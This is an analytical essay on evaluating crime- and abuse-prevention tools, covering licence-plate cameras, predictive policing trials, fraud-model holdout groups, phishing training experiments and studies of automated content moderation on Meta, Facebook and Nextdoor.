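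The 11% also depends on how the agencies are averaged. Reason reports that, according to West, it appears only when agencies that started with more thefts are given extra weight. When agencies are weighted equally or by population, the change in thefts is not statistically significant. Suppose a city with 1,000 thefts cuts them by 20% while nine towns with 50 each see no change. The average agency has improved by 2%, but total thefts are down by 14%. The first figure is more relevant to a small-town police chief and the second to a national official. Flock takes the pattern to mean that cameras help most where theft is worst. That may be true, but the places with the most theft are also the most likely to have bought cameras because of an unusually bad year.

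Flock's summary says that arrests for vehicle theft rose by 15.9%, but the figure is for arrests per theft, which rises if thefts fall while the number of arrests stays the same. Nationally, police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. At that rate, police in a city with 1,000 thefts would make 82 arrests. If thefts fell to 890 and the arrest rate rose by 15.9%, they would make about 85. The cameras may therefore have led to three more arrests for every thousand original thefts, a much smaller increase than 15.9%.

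A tool can be involved in recovering many stolen cars without increasing the share recovered. In Flock's customer survey, more than 40% of agencies said that the technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Yet Mourtgos and Adams found no improvement in recovery across all stolen cars. Both findings can be true if police would have found most of the recovered cars without the technology. The two researchers explain that owners locate many stolen cars themselves, and others turn up crashed or abandoned.

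Displacement could also shrink the benefit, as Gonzalez-Navarro found with Ford's trackers in Mexico. If thieves avoid a town with cameras and steal in the next one, the estimate would stay close to 11% even if every prevented theft had moved, because few of the 1,800 agencies used for comparison are next door. An evaluator would need to test separately whether thefts rose in towns that border an adopter, or fell there because thieves avoided the whole area. The City Journal account gives no figure for either.

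Any estimate of net benefit also has to account for harm the cameras cause. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* cites at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers, some at gunpoint, because of plate-reader errors. About a third were camera errors, and most of the rest were human errors. Mourtgos and Adams say their study does not measure such harm.

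The most defensible reading of the paper seems to be a real reduction of around 5%, though the effect could be twice that or close to zero. A 5% reduction would be worthwhile for a city with thousands of thefts, but it is far less than solving a tenth of the nation's crime.

### Patrol cars, Charlotte and Denver

Earlier research is less encouraging, though most of it tested older equipment. Two American experiments in the early 2010s randomly assigned police patrols with car-mounted plate readers. In the first, patrols in places with a lot of car theft had no detectable effect on thefts. In the second, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), officers recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but thefts did not fall. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works, rates the approach "ineffective".

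A related 2013 study by Koper, Taylor and Woods compared patrols that had plate readers with patrols in which officers checked plates by hand, a comparator that most tests of defensive tools lack. According to Reason Foundation, car thefts fell in the weeks after the patrols only where officers had checked plates by hand. Drug crime fell on the routes patrolled with plate readers but rose on the others, so some of it may have moved there.

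The closest precedent for fixed cameras like Flock's is Charlotte, North Carolina, which installed nearly 100 of them. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) studied car theft, theft of car parts, and robbery there. They used survival analysis, which tracks each case until the police close it and includes cases that remain unsolved. In the areas with the most cameras, the police got better at solving car thefts and robberies. But once Koper and Lum adjusted for differences between the cases, chance could explain the improvement, and the number of cameras in an area had almost no relationship to the number of cases solved.

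Reason Foundation adds that Charlotte was also running a real-time crime centre and an extensive network of ordinary cameras, whose effects the study could not separate from those of the plate readers. These other systems could have caused improvements attributed to the plate readers, or they could have left the plate readers little to add. In the second case, Charlotte's result is a fair measure of uplift for a well-equipped city but is less informative about a town with no such systems.

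Two other local studies show how seasonal changes and other programmes can make before-and-after comparisons misleading. In Buffalo, New York, police used plate readers at roadblocks, and a simple before-and-after comparison showed a fall in violent crime. When the researchers adjusted for the time of year, they found a rise instead. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, an evaluation published in 2025 found that shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after police expanded their camera network, but the city had started another crime-fighting programme in the same month.

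The figures people quote most in public arguments come from single cities and are even weaker evidence. The clearance rate in a city such as Atlanta, where Flock is based, can rise because police solved more crimes, because residents reported fewer, or because detectives closed a backlog from earlier years. Without similar cities for comparison, a change in the rate is poor evidence of whether cameras work.

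Denver is now used as evidence against Flock cameras. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026) also notes that thefts in the Denver area began falling by 2023, a year before the city started installing the cameras. The cameras therefore cannot have started the decline. Consistent with this, the Colorado Department of Public Safety (2024) reports that vehicle thefts across the state fell 17%, from 785.7 per 100,000 residents in 2022 to 654.8 in 2023.

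The cameras may still have contributed to the decline. If thefts would have fallen from 100 to 80 without cameras and to 75 with them, they would still fall with the cameras switched off. Some effects might also outlast the cameras, since thieves may not know that the police have stopped watching, and those the cameras helped catch may still be in prison. The Denver police believe that the cameras deter thieves, and describe them as one part of their efforts during the decline.

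Studying many cities that switch off their cameras could give much better evidence than studying one. Some cities are cancelling their contracts because of public anger over privacy, and that decision has less to do with recent thefts than a decision to buy cameras during a surge in theft. Selection would still be a worry, since cancelling is easier when theft is low, but researchers could compare cities that cancelled with similar ones that narrowly voted to keep the cameras.

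The National Policing Institute, a research organisation, planned a broader comparison. In *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*, it reports that 93 agencies in 27 states had agreed to take part by June 2022. The institute intended to estimate the effect of fixed cameras at each agency and the average effect across all of them, which would show whether results like Charlotte's are typical.

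West considers it unrealistic to decide at random which police agencies get cameras, but deciding at random who gets them first would be easier. A city installing 60 cameras over a year could draw lots to decide which junctions get them first, and a vendor with a waiting list could do the same for its customers. Police have already accepted random assignment for patrol cars with plate readers and for predictive policing software, which chooses where officers should patrol.

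## Randomised trials and holdout groups in live systems

Random assignment removes selection bias. If a lottery decides who gets a tool, careful and careless firms are equally likely to get it, so any later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the tool. Randomising is easiest in systems that make thousands of small decisions a day, such as payment systems, because the operator can randomise individual payments instead of whole companies.

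### Letting some blocked payments through

A bank usually learns within weeks whether a payment it approved was fraudulent, because the cardholder complains if it was, but, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out, it never learns this about a payment it blocked. This is called the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is the record of how a case turned out. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them.

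The solution is a holdout group, a random share of cases on which the tool is not allowed to act:

1. The model scores every payment for risk.
2. It marks every payment above a certain score for blocking.
3. A random draw selects a small share of the marked payments, and the bank lets these through.
4. The bank waits for complaints, counts the frauds among the released payments and scales the count up to all the marked ones.

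Suppose a model flags 100,000 payments worth £10 million as suspected fraud, and the bank releases 1,000 of them at random. Of those, 400 prove fraudulent, averaging £80 each. Each released payment represents 100 flagged ones, so the model caught about 40,000 frauds worth £3.2 million. The other £6.8 million or so came from genuine customers.

To find the model's defensive uplift, the bank also runs its old rules silently on the same 1,000 payments. If the rules would have stopped 240 of the 400 frauds (60%), the model's own contribution is the remaining 40% of £3.2 million, or £1.28 million. The bank should then subtract any fraud that the old rules would have caught but the model missed, which it can count directly because those payments went through.

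The sample is large enough to give a useful estimate. The margin of error on the 40% is about three percentage points, so the real fraud is roughly between £3.0 million and £3.4 million, though the range is a little wider because frauds vary in size. The test costs £32,000 in fraud, but the bank also accepts about £68,000 of genuine payments that it would otherwise have refused.

The £1.28 million does not account for displacement. Some of the thieves will have moved to another bank or another kind of fraud, which the holdout does not measure. The figure also covers only the attempts that thieves made while the model was running. If the model discourages some thieves from trying, its real effect is larger.

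### How payment companies do it

Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com describe control groups of this kind as a common but expensive remedy in online commerce (*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, 2021). In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payment company Stripe uses the method.

Stripe needed a holdout group for training its models as well as measuring them. A year after its first fraud model, the company trained a new one with the same method and the same amount of data, and it performed much worse. Manapat says the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters adapting. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so much of the fraud was missing from the new model's training data. A company that never releases a blocked payment may therefore train a worse model, and it also leaves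 that model's performance unmeasured.

Releasing the same share of every marked payment is wasteful, because the model is nearly certain about some of them and unsure about others. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the blocking score and very few at the top of the scale. The bank then weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release:

estimated fraud = sum over released frauds of (value ÷ probability of release)

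A released fraud that had a 20% chance of release counts as five frauds, and one that had a 5% chance counts as 20. These weights can become too large. If the bank releases one in 10,000 of the riskiest payments, a single fraud among those released counts as 10,000. Stripe's early estimates, calculated over a moving 90-day period, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

Repeated attempts cause a different error. A thief whose card fails may try it ten times, so Manapat advises releasing or blocking all attempts in a checkout session together. Suppose the 40,000 frauds in the example were really 10,000 purchases, each attempted four times. Without the model, each thief would have succeeded at the first attempt, and the loss would have been £0.8 million instead of £3.2 million, unless the thieves used the cards again.

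The figures in Manapat's talk are invented to show the arithmetic, so they do not measure how much fraud Stripe prevents. Companies that already run holdouts could publish how much fraud their systems prevent without disclosing how their models work.

*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) uses statistical matching as a cheaper substitute for a holdout group to estimate how many blocked users were innocent, and reports acceptable errors in several cases. Methods like this depend on finding allowed cases that resemble the blocked ones, and few allowed payments resemble those a model blocks most confidently.

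Insurers have the reverse problem, since they learn whether a claim was false only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can mislead a model about what fraud looks like. It recommends choosing claims at random, with higher odds for more suspicious ones. Medicare could have measured the uplift of its Fraud Prevention System in a similar way, by having contractors choose at random between the software's leads and hotline tips.

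### Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Shreveport

Police cannot randomise individual crimes, but they can randomise days or districts. Researchers have done both to test predictive policing software.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. It gives each small area a long-run level of risk, which it raises temporarily after each crime. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, the algorithm and a human analyst each produced a daily map that marked, for each shift, 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres where they predicted burglaries and vehicle crime. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds. The trial lasted 510 days in all.

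The algorithm predicted crime more accurately than the analyst. In one division, its boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes on days when officers were not using its map, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes on days when officers were not using the analyst's map. Mohler and colleagues also report that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analyst's maps had no significant effect.

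The 7.4% does not come from comparing algorithm days with analyst days. It comes from this equation:

crimes per day = division's average + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes + error

On algorithm days, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (β ≈ −0.001). At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would have had 58 with no patrol in the boxes.

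The lottery determined which map officers used, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time, and they had less time on days with many crimes, so busy days would combine high crime with little patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing. The coefficient for the analyst's maps was also negative and about half as large, and the difference between the two coefficients could easily be due to chance.

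The published counts can be used to compare crime on the days that the lottery assigned to the algorithm and to the analyst. In the Foothill division, which had 62 days of each kind, there were 346 crimes on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days. In Southwest, with 117 days of each, there were 981 and 986. Across all three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of at least six points. The results are therefore consistent with the algorithm reducing crime by 7% or increasing it by 5% relative to a human analyst. If patrols on one day also deterred crime on the next, the comparison would understate any difference between the two. But Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol fades within about two hours.

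Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing, and three more sat on its advisory board. They disclosed this in the paper.

The trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomised districts instead of days. According to RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), the police matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to receive maps from a statistical model of property crime. The others used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations, so the trial again compared the model with the existing method. After seven months, RAND found no statistical evidence that crime had fallen more in the districts with the model.

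The trial had little chance of detecting an effect. A coin toss decided which district in each of the three pairs got the model, so there were only eight possible assignments. Even if the district with the model had done better in every pair, that result would have had a one in eight chance of occurring with a useless model, far above the usual 5% threshold.

The police also applied the programme unevenly. The monthly meetings where commanders were to agree on tactics never took place, and the hours devoted to the programme fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, when effort was high, two of the three districts with the model had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. Those two shared a commander, who assigned dedicated patrols and a supervising sergeant. This may show that committed policing can reduce crime, but the result came from analysing parts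 of the data separately, and the reduction did not last.

CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a guide to police research from George Mason University, rates the Los Angeles trial "very rigorous" and the practice "effective". For Shreveport, it records "no evidence of an effect". But neither trial found a clear gain from the software over the maps that police already had, so on that comparison the two results are much closer than the ratings.

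A later trial, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), tested how officers should use the forecasts by randomly assigning 20 police districts to four conditions. In one, a marked car patrolled only the predicted areas, and property crime there was 31% lower than expected. The benefit lasted after the car left, with property crime 40% lower than expected over the next eight hours. Neither telling officers about the areas at roll call nor using unmarked cars made a meaningful difference.

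The control districts had neither the forecasts nor an extra car, so the 31% measures their combined effect. The areas were also so small, at 500 feet square, and had so few crimes that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect a real effect. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe examined alternative designs and found only one with acceptable power, which used larger areas with more crime.

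### Phishing training in a hospital system

The best recent field trial in cybersecurity tested an alternative to AI defences, training employees to recognise phishing. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of these exercises. Four randomly chosen groups received different kinds of lesson, while employees in a fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

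On average across the ten emails, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 points was statistically significant but of little practical use, because an intruder may need only one person to click. In an organisation of 1,000 people, training would reduce the number who click on such an email from about 138 to 120.

The choice of email affected clicks far more than the training did. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could report a 94% fall in clicks without training anybody. An AI filter could likewise appear effective if attackers' emails were cruder after it was installed.

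Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on later emails. Ho and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect, since people who finish a lesson are probably more careful to begin with. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. A fair test compares everyone assigned to training, including those who didn't finish it, with everyone who wasn't assigned, because some employees will ignore the training a company buys.

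Training did even worse in an earlier trial. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and trained a random half. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The researchers suggest that some employees may have misread the lesson as a sign that the company had protected them.

In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a talk about the hospital trial, Dameff and Mirian (2025) urged the industry to treat security research like medical research and asked whether vendors should be the ones to collect and analyse the data.

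Tests of AI help against scams have so far been more like laboratory experiments. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants sat in a conference room, watched a simulated phone scam and judged whether each utterance belonged to a scam call. Some received AI alerts and a control group received none. People who know they are judging a call may be more suspicious than people who receive one unexpectedly. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), young participants with AI help identified messaging scams more accurately than those without it, even though they gave the help lower ratings. User ratings alone would therefore have understated the tool's benefit to this group. The randomised trials of AI assistants for security analysts also used simulated attacks or prepared sets of emails, so none of these experiments measured losses.

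### Why breach trials are rare

Clicks are common and breaches are rare, which makes breaches much harder to study. The standard formula for the number of organisations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly breach rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If a tool cuts the rate from 5% to 3.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0813 ÷ 0.000225, or about 2,800 organisations per group. A vendor would have to persuade about 5,600 organisations to be randomly assigned to get its product or go without it, then follow them all for a year.

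A smaller trial may do more harm than good. With 500 organisations per group, it would detect the same effect only about one time in five. The measured fall would have to be about 2.5 points to be statistically significant, but the true fall is 1.5, so any significant result would exaggerate the tool's benefit by at least two thirds. If vendors publish only their successes, most published results will exaggerate the benefit.

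### Designs that need fewer organisations

A trial can be smaller if it measures something more frequent than breaches. Suppose hired testers attack every organisation in the study and break into 50% of those without the tool and 35% of those with it. The proportional cut is the same as before, 30%, but about 170 organisations per group are enough to detect it. However, real intruders may not behave like the testers. A vendor can also tune its product to the test, as a company could tune its filter to recognise the fake emails used in training exercises.

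Randomising groups of organisations, called a cluster design, makes a trial easier to run but usually means it needs more organisations. Many small firms buy their security from an outside provider, and giving the tool to all of a provider's clients is simpler than giving it to half of them. But clients of the same provider tend to be breached together, so each adds less information than an unrelated firm would. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of firms per provider and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 20 firms per provider and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many firms as one that randomises them individually.

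In a stepped-wedge design, every participant gets the tool, but in random order. Corona-Fraga and colleagues recommend one as the next step after their study of 15 organisations, which adopted security measures chosen with a new method of scoring cyber risk. Incidents fell by an average of 35% from the six months before adoption to the six months after, ranging from 4% at a finance firm to 51% at a public agency. All 15 adopted the measures, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

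Suppose 15 organisations draw lots for three starting dates. The table gives invented numbers of incidents for each group of five, with the periods after each group's start in bold.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 30 | **22** | **20** | **18** |
| Middle starters | 30 | 28 | **20** | **18** |
| Late starters | 30 | 28 | 26 | **18** |

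In months 4 to 6, the early starters had 22 incidents and the organisations still waiting had 28, so the tool prevented six incidents, about a fifth. A before-and-after study of the early starters would find a larger fall of a third, from 30 to an average of 20, because incidents were also falling at organisations without the tool. The last period doesn't help estimate the effect, because no organisations are still waiting.

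Insurers could run the largest trials, because they already record claims from thousands of customers and could offer a tool free to a random half of them. To keep the benefit of randomisation, they would have to compare everyone offered the tool, including those who never installed it, with everyone else. This dilutes the measured effect. If only half install the tool, the breach rate in the group offered it falls from 5% to 4.25% instead of 3.5%, and the trial needs about 12,300 customers per group. Few insurers have that many similar customers, but several could run the same trial and pool the results.

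### When the groups affect each other

A lottery makes the groups alike at the start, but displacement can still inflate the difference between them afterwards. Researchers can measure displacement by also randomising the share of firms in each industry that get the tool. Suppose the breach rate is 5% in industries where no firm has the tool. In other industries, chosen by lottery, a random half of the firms have it, and the breach rate is 3.5% for those firms and 5.6% for the rest. Comparing firms within those industries gives a benefit of 2.1 percentage points. But the average rate there is 4.55%, only 0.45 points lower than in industries without the tool. Since only half of the firms have the tool, the net reduction is 0.9 points per protected firm, less than half of the apparent benefit. If the rate for firms without the tool had instead fallen below 5%, the comparison with industries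 where no firm has it would have shown a diffusion of benefits.

Holdouts can also change what criminals do. If thieves learn that a bank lets through one in a hundred of the payments it would otherwise block, they can send thousands of payments so that some succeed. The bank can limit this by randomising once per card or customer instead of per attempt, and by capping the value it lets through.

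### The ethics of withholding protection

Customers have good reason to be angry if their bank suspects a payment is fraudulent and deliberately lets it through as a test. The bank can refund them at once, but somebody still bears the loss. Manapat explains that when a cardholder disputes an online purchase, the shop usually loses the money, so a payment company that releases suspicious payments this way should compensate the shop. He suggests setting a fixed monthly budget for these losses, for example $10,000.

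A refund does not recover the money from the criminals, who keep the £32,000 in the worked example. But the bank learns from the test that 60% of the payments it flags are genuine. Without the test, it would keep refusing tens of thousands of honest customers and have no reliable way of knowing it.

The bank can also run the test without leaving anyone worse protected than before. It would draw the released payments only from those that the new model marks and the old rules would have allowed. This sample is enough to calculate the £1.28 million, and the bank does not have to release fraud that both systems recognise. Mohler and colleagues similarly compared the patrol algorithm with existing police practice, because they considered a control group with no policing unethical and impractical.

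The objection also depends on the protection working. Withholding phishing training did the hospital's control group very little harm, and in the earlier trial the untrained half did better. When nobody knows whether a defence helps, giving it to everyone also exposes people to unknown effects, and leaves no control group to measure those effects against.

Consent is harder to settle because employees who know they are in a phishing trial will look at their email more carefully, which spoils the result. The hospital told its staff that it ran phishing exercises but not when, and promised that the results would not affect their jobs. The university's review board decided that the analysis did not count as research on human subjects, because the hospital had already collected the data and the researchers received it without names. Banks could give customers a similar general notice and the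 right to opt out, though customers who opted out might differ from the rest.

A refund cannot make up for some harms. To measure a filter, a bank should not release a transfer that may empty a pensioner's savings account, and a platform should not leave up images of child abuse. The bank can instead hold suspicious payments and phone a random sample of the customers. Tocker warns that manual checks take a lot of labour and are often wrong. They are least reliable for scams, because a victim who still trusts the scammer will insist that the payment is genuine. Platforms can learn something without deliberately releasing harmful material by comparing cases that fall just above and just below the score at which their software acts.

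## Automated moderation of abuse

Social media platforms publish more figures about abuse than banks do about fraud. For each kind of abuse, such as bullying or hateful conduct, Meta reports how many items it acted on and the proactive rate, which is the share of those items it found before any user reported them. It also reports prevalence, the share of all views that are of content that breaks its rules. It estimates this by sampling views and having reviewers label the content.

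Removals and the proactive rate measure moderation output, and both can improve while users see more abuse. A hypothetical platform has 100 million views a year. Abusive posts that its software catches get no views, those that users report get 100 views each before removal, and those that nobody catches get 1,000 each.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Caught by software | 600 | 1,140 |
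| Removed after a user's report | 200 | 60 |
| Never removed | 200 | 800 |
| Proactive rate | 75% | 95% |
| Views of abusive posts | 220,000 | 806,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.22% | 0.81% |

Abusive posts doubled in the second year, and the software caught 57% of them, down from 60%. The proactive rate rose anyway because users reported less, perhaps because they had stopped expecting a response. The platform could truthfully announce 50% more removals, nearly all of them before any report. Prevalence, which includes the posts the platform missed, nearly quadrupled.

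Something similar happened with fake accounts on Facebook. In a filing under the European Union's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) reported acting on 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from 4% to 5%. Rounding may exaggerate the rise, but the estimated share did not fall even though Meta acted on 59% more accounts.

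Meta's figures for fraud have no such check. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither number measures how many scam ads people saw or how much money they lost.

### Reading a change in prevalence

Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes a fall in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook to large language models that closed gaps in the company's enforcement. The prevalence of this content fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to "real world events". Both explanations may be right, but events can also lower prevalence. When violent content fell by about as much in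 late 2025, Meta credited adjustments to its detection technology.

Changes in how reviewers label posts can shift measured prevalence by as much as the effects that Meta claims. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same explanation for several earlier increases. The fall that Meta credits to language models is smaller, at a little under a third.

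In March 2026 Meta also said that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed the fall in nudity, so the removal software and the measuring method may have changed at the same time. Also, if similar models remove posts and label the samples, they will often miss the same posts, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Meta could test for this by having people label the same sample and publishing both results.

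Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. A platform can usually reduce prevalence by removing more borderline posts, so a fall in prevalence is stronger evidence that the detector has improved if precision has not dropped.

### Meta's retreat from automated removal

In January 2025 Meta scaled back automated enforcement against violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment, and relied more on user reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, studied the consequences in a June 2026 report. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), CCDH used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of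 the US House of Representatives. The last column shows CCDH's counts divided by the number of comments.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change in number | Change per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | ×2.5 | |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | ×4.2 | +66% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | ×4.3 | +71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | ×2.5 | none |

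The number of comments more than doubled, partly because Meta had also begun recommending political content more actively. This growth in comments accounts for the whole rise in harassment and much of the rise in the other two categories. The fourfold increase in threats is the relevant figure for a politician who receives them, but it is far too high as a measure of what the moderation software had been preventing.

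Even the increase per comment may have other causes. Recommending political posts to strangers probably brought in more hostile readers. Donald Trump also returned to the presidency that month, and the change of government could have made people angrier with Congress. CCDH's classification was about 79% accurate, but its errors matter less for the trend if they were similar in both periods.

Meta did not cut enforcement in response to a fall in abuse, which is one feature of a good natural experiment, but the study lacks a comparison group. Researchers could add comments about the same 100 politicians from a platform that did not change its moderation, and use difference-in-differences to remove the effect of political news. They could also compare the three areas with child exploitation and terrorism, where Meta kept its automated enforcement, though those harms may follow different trends.

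Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025. Meta and CCDH could both be right, for two reasons. First, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company had rewritten its rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and posts that no longer break the rules don't count toward prevalence, however many people see them. Second, prevalence is an average over billions of views, so it would barely move if abuse of a hundred politicians quadrupled.

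Automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two half-years. Meta presents the change as a way to make fewer mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement errors in the United States fell by more than 75%. But fewer errors cannot explain the whole drop of 17.8 million removals. Even if one in five of the original 35 million had been a mistake, eliminating every mistake would account for only 7 million of the drop. The rest were probably posts that broke the rules and stayed up, or posts that the new rules allowed.

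An outside measure with a fixed definition of abuse would avoid this dispute. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) takes this approach to Twitter, using tweets labelled by hand against the platform's policy at the time. It then simulates teams of people and AI to estimate the staff and money needed to reduce users' exposure to hate speech.

### Comparing comments on either side of a cut-off

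Automated moderation software usually acts when a score passes a fixed threshold, so content on either side of the threshold can serve as comparison groups. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method to study 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which supplied the data.

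Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, it hid the comment from readers who had not chosen to see everything. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author.

Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are almost alike, and which side they fall on depends on small quirks of wording. A sudden change in later behaviour at the threshold is therefore probably due to the deletion. This method is called regression discontinuity.

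The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook deleted some comments below it after users complained, and other systems protected some comments above it. The researchers allowed for this with a "fuzzy" version of the method:

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 70% just above it, and commenters average 0.30 later violations just below the threshold and 0.24 just above it. Raising the deletion rate by 60 percentage points reduces later violations by 0.06 per commenter, so one deletion prevents an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.6, or 0.10, violations.

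The study found these effects. A violation here is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome | Effect of a deletion | Average just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in the thread | −13.2 | 27.7 |
| Later violations in the thread | −0.95 | 1.5 |
| Author's comments in the next week | −4.6 | 13 |
| Author's violations in the next week | −0.12 | 0.23 |

The thread results cover discussions with 20 or fewer comments before the deletion, and the author results cover people with no recent violations. In those short threads, other people also broke the rules less often, which suggests early deletion can stop an argument from escalating. The true reduction could be from 0.3 to 1.6 violations. Longer threads showed no clear effect. Four weeks after a deletion, authors were commenting about as much as before but still had 0.19 fewer violations, so they seem to have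 changed what they wrote and not just posted less.

The same system that deleted the comments also counted the later violations, which is a weakness. An author who learned to misspell a threat so that the software missed it would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. Having people label a sample of later comments would show how often that happened.

The results also apply only near the threshold. Someone whose comment barely qualifies for deletion may be an ordinary person who lost their temper and will heed a warning, but a determined harasser whose threats score 0.99 may ignore it or open another account. The study cannot show how deletion affects such a harasser, or what would happen if Facebook moved the threshold a long way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, so the study compared deletion with hiding and may have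 understated deletion's full effect.

A bank could use the same method on blocked payments, but only if fraudsters cannot adjust their payments to score just below the threshold. If a gang tests a filter until its payments pass, fraud will concentrate just below the threshold, and payments on the two sides will no longer be comparable. An unusual cluster of payments just below the threshold would be a warning sign.

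### Hiding posts without telling anyone

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on behaviour in the Facebook study. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of hiding on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial hid offensive content from half of its 100,000 users.

In the first trial, the filter acted only after a member reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, software scored posts and comments as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter measurably changed how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive content they wrote.

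The filter caused the 95% reduction in exposure, because a lottery decided who got it. But the same software decided which posts to hide and which to count as offensive, so the figure leaves out offensive posts the software failed to recognise.

The trials are less conclusive about whether people wrote fewer offensive posts, because hardly anyone writes them. In the first trial, the average user without the filter wrote 0.012 offensive comments in a month, and the numbers varied so much that the trial would probably have missed a drop of less than half. Deletion may work partly through the warning, which people never get when their comments are only hidden. A trial could test this by deleting the same kinds of comments with and without a warning.

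### From online hate to attacks on refugees

A drop in abusive posts does not necessarily mean that fewer people are hurt. The best evidence of a link comes from Germany, where the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened large platforms with fines if they failed to remove hateful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media (a measure of how much places typically differ from the average). If two towns would each have had 100 such crimes without the law, and one was a standard deviation more exposed than the other, the more exposed town would have had about one fewer crime than the other with the law in place.

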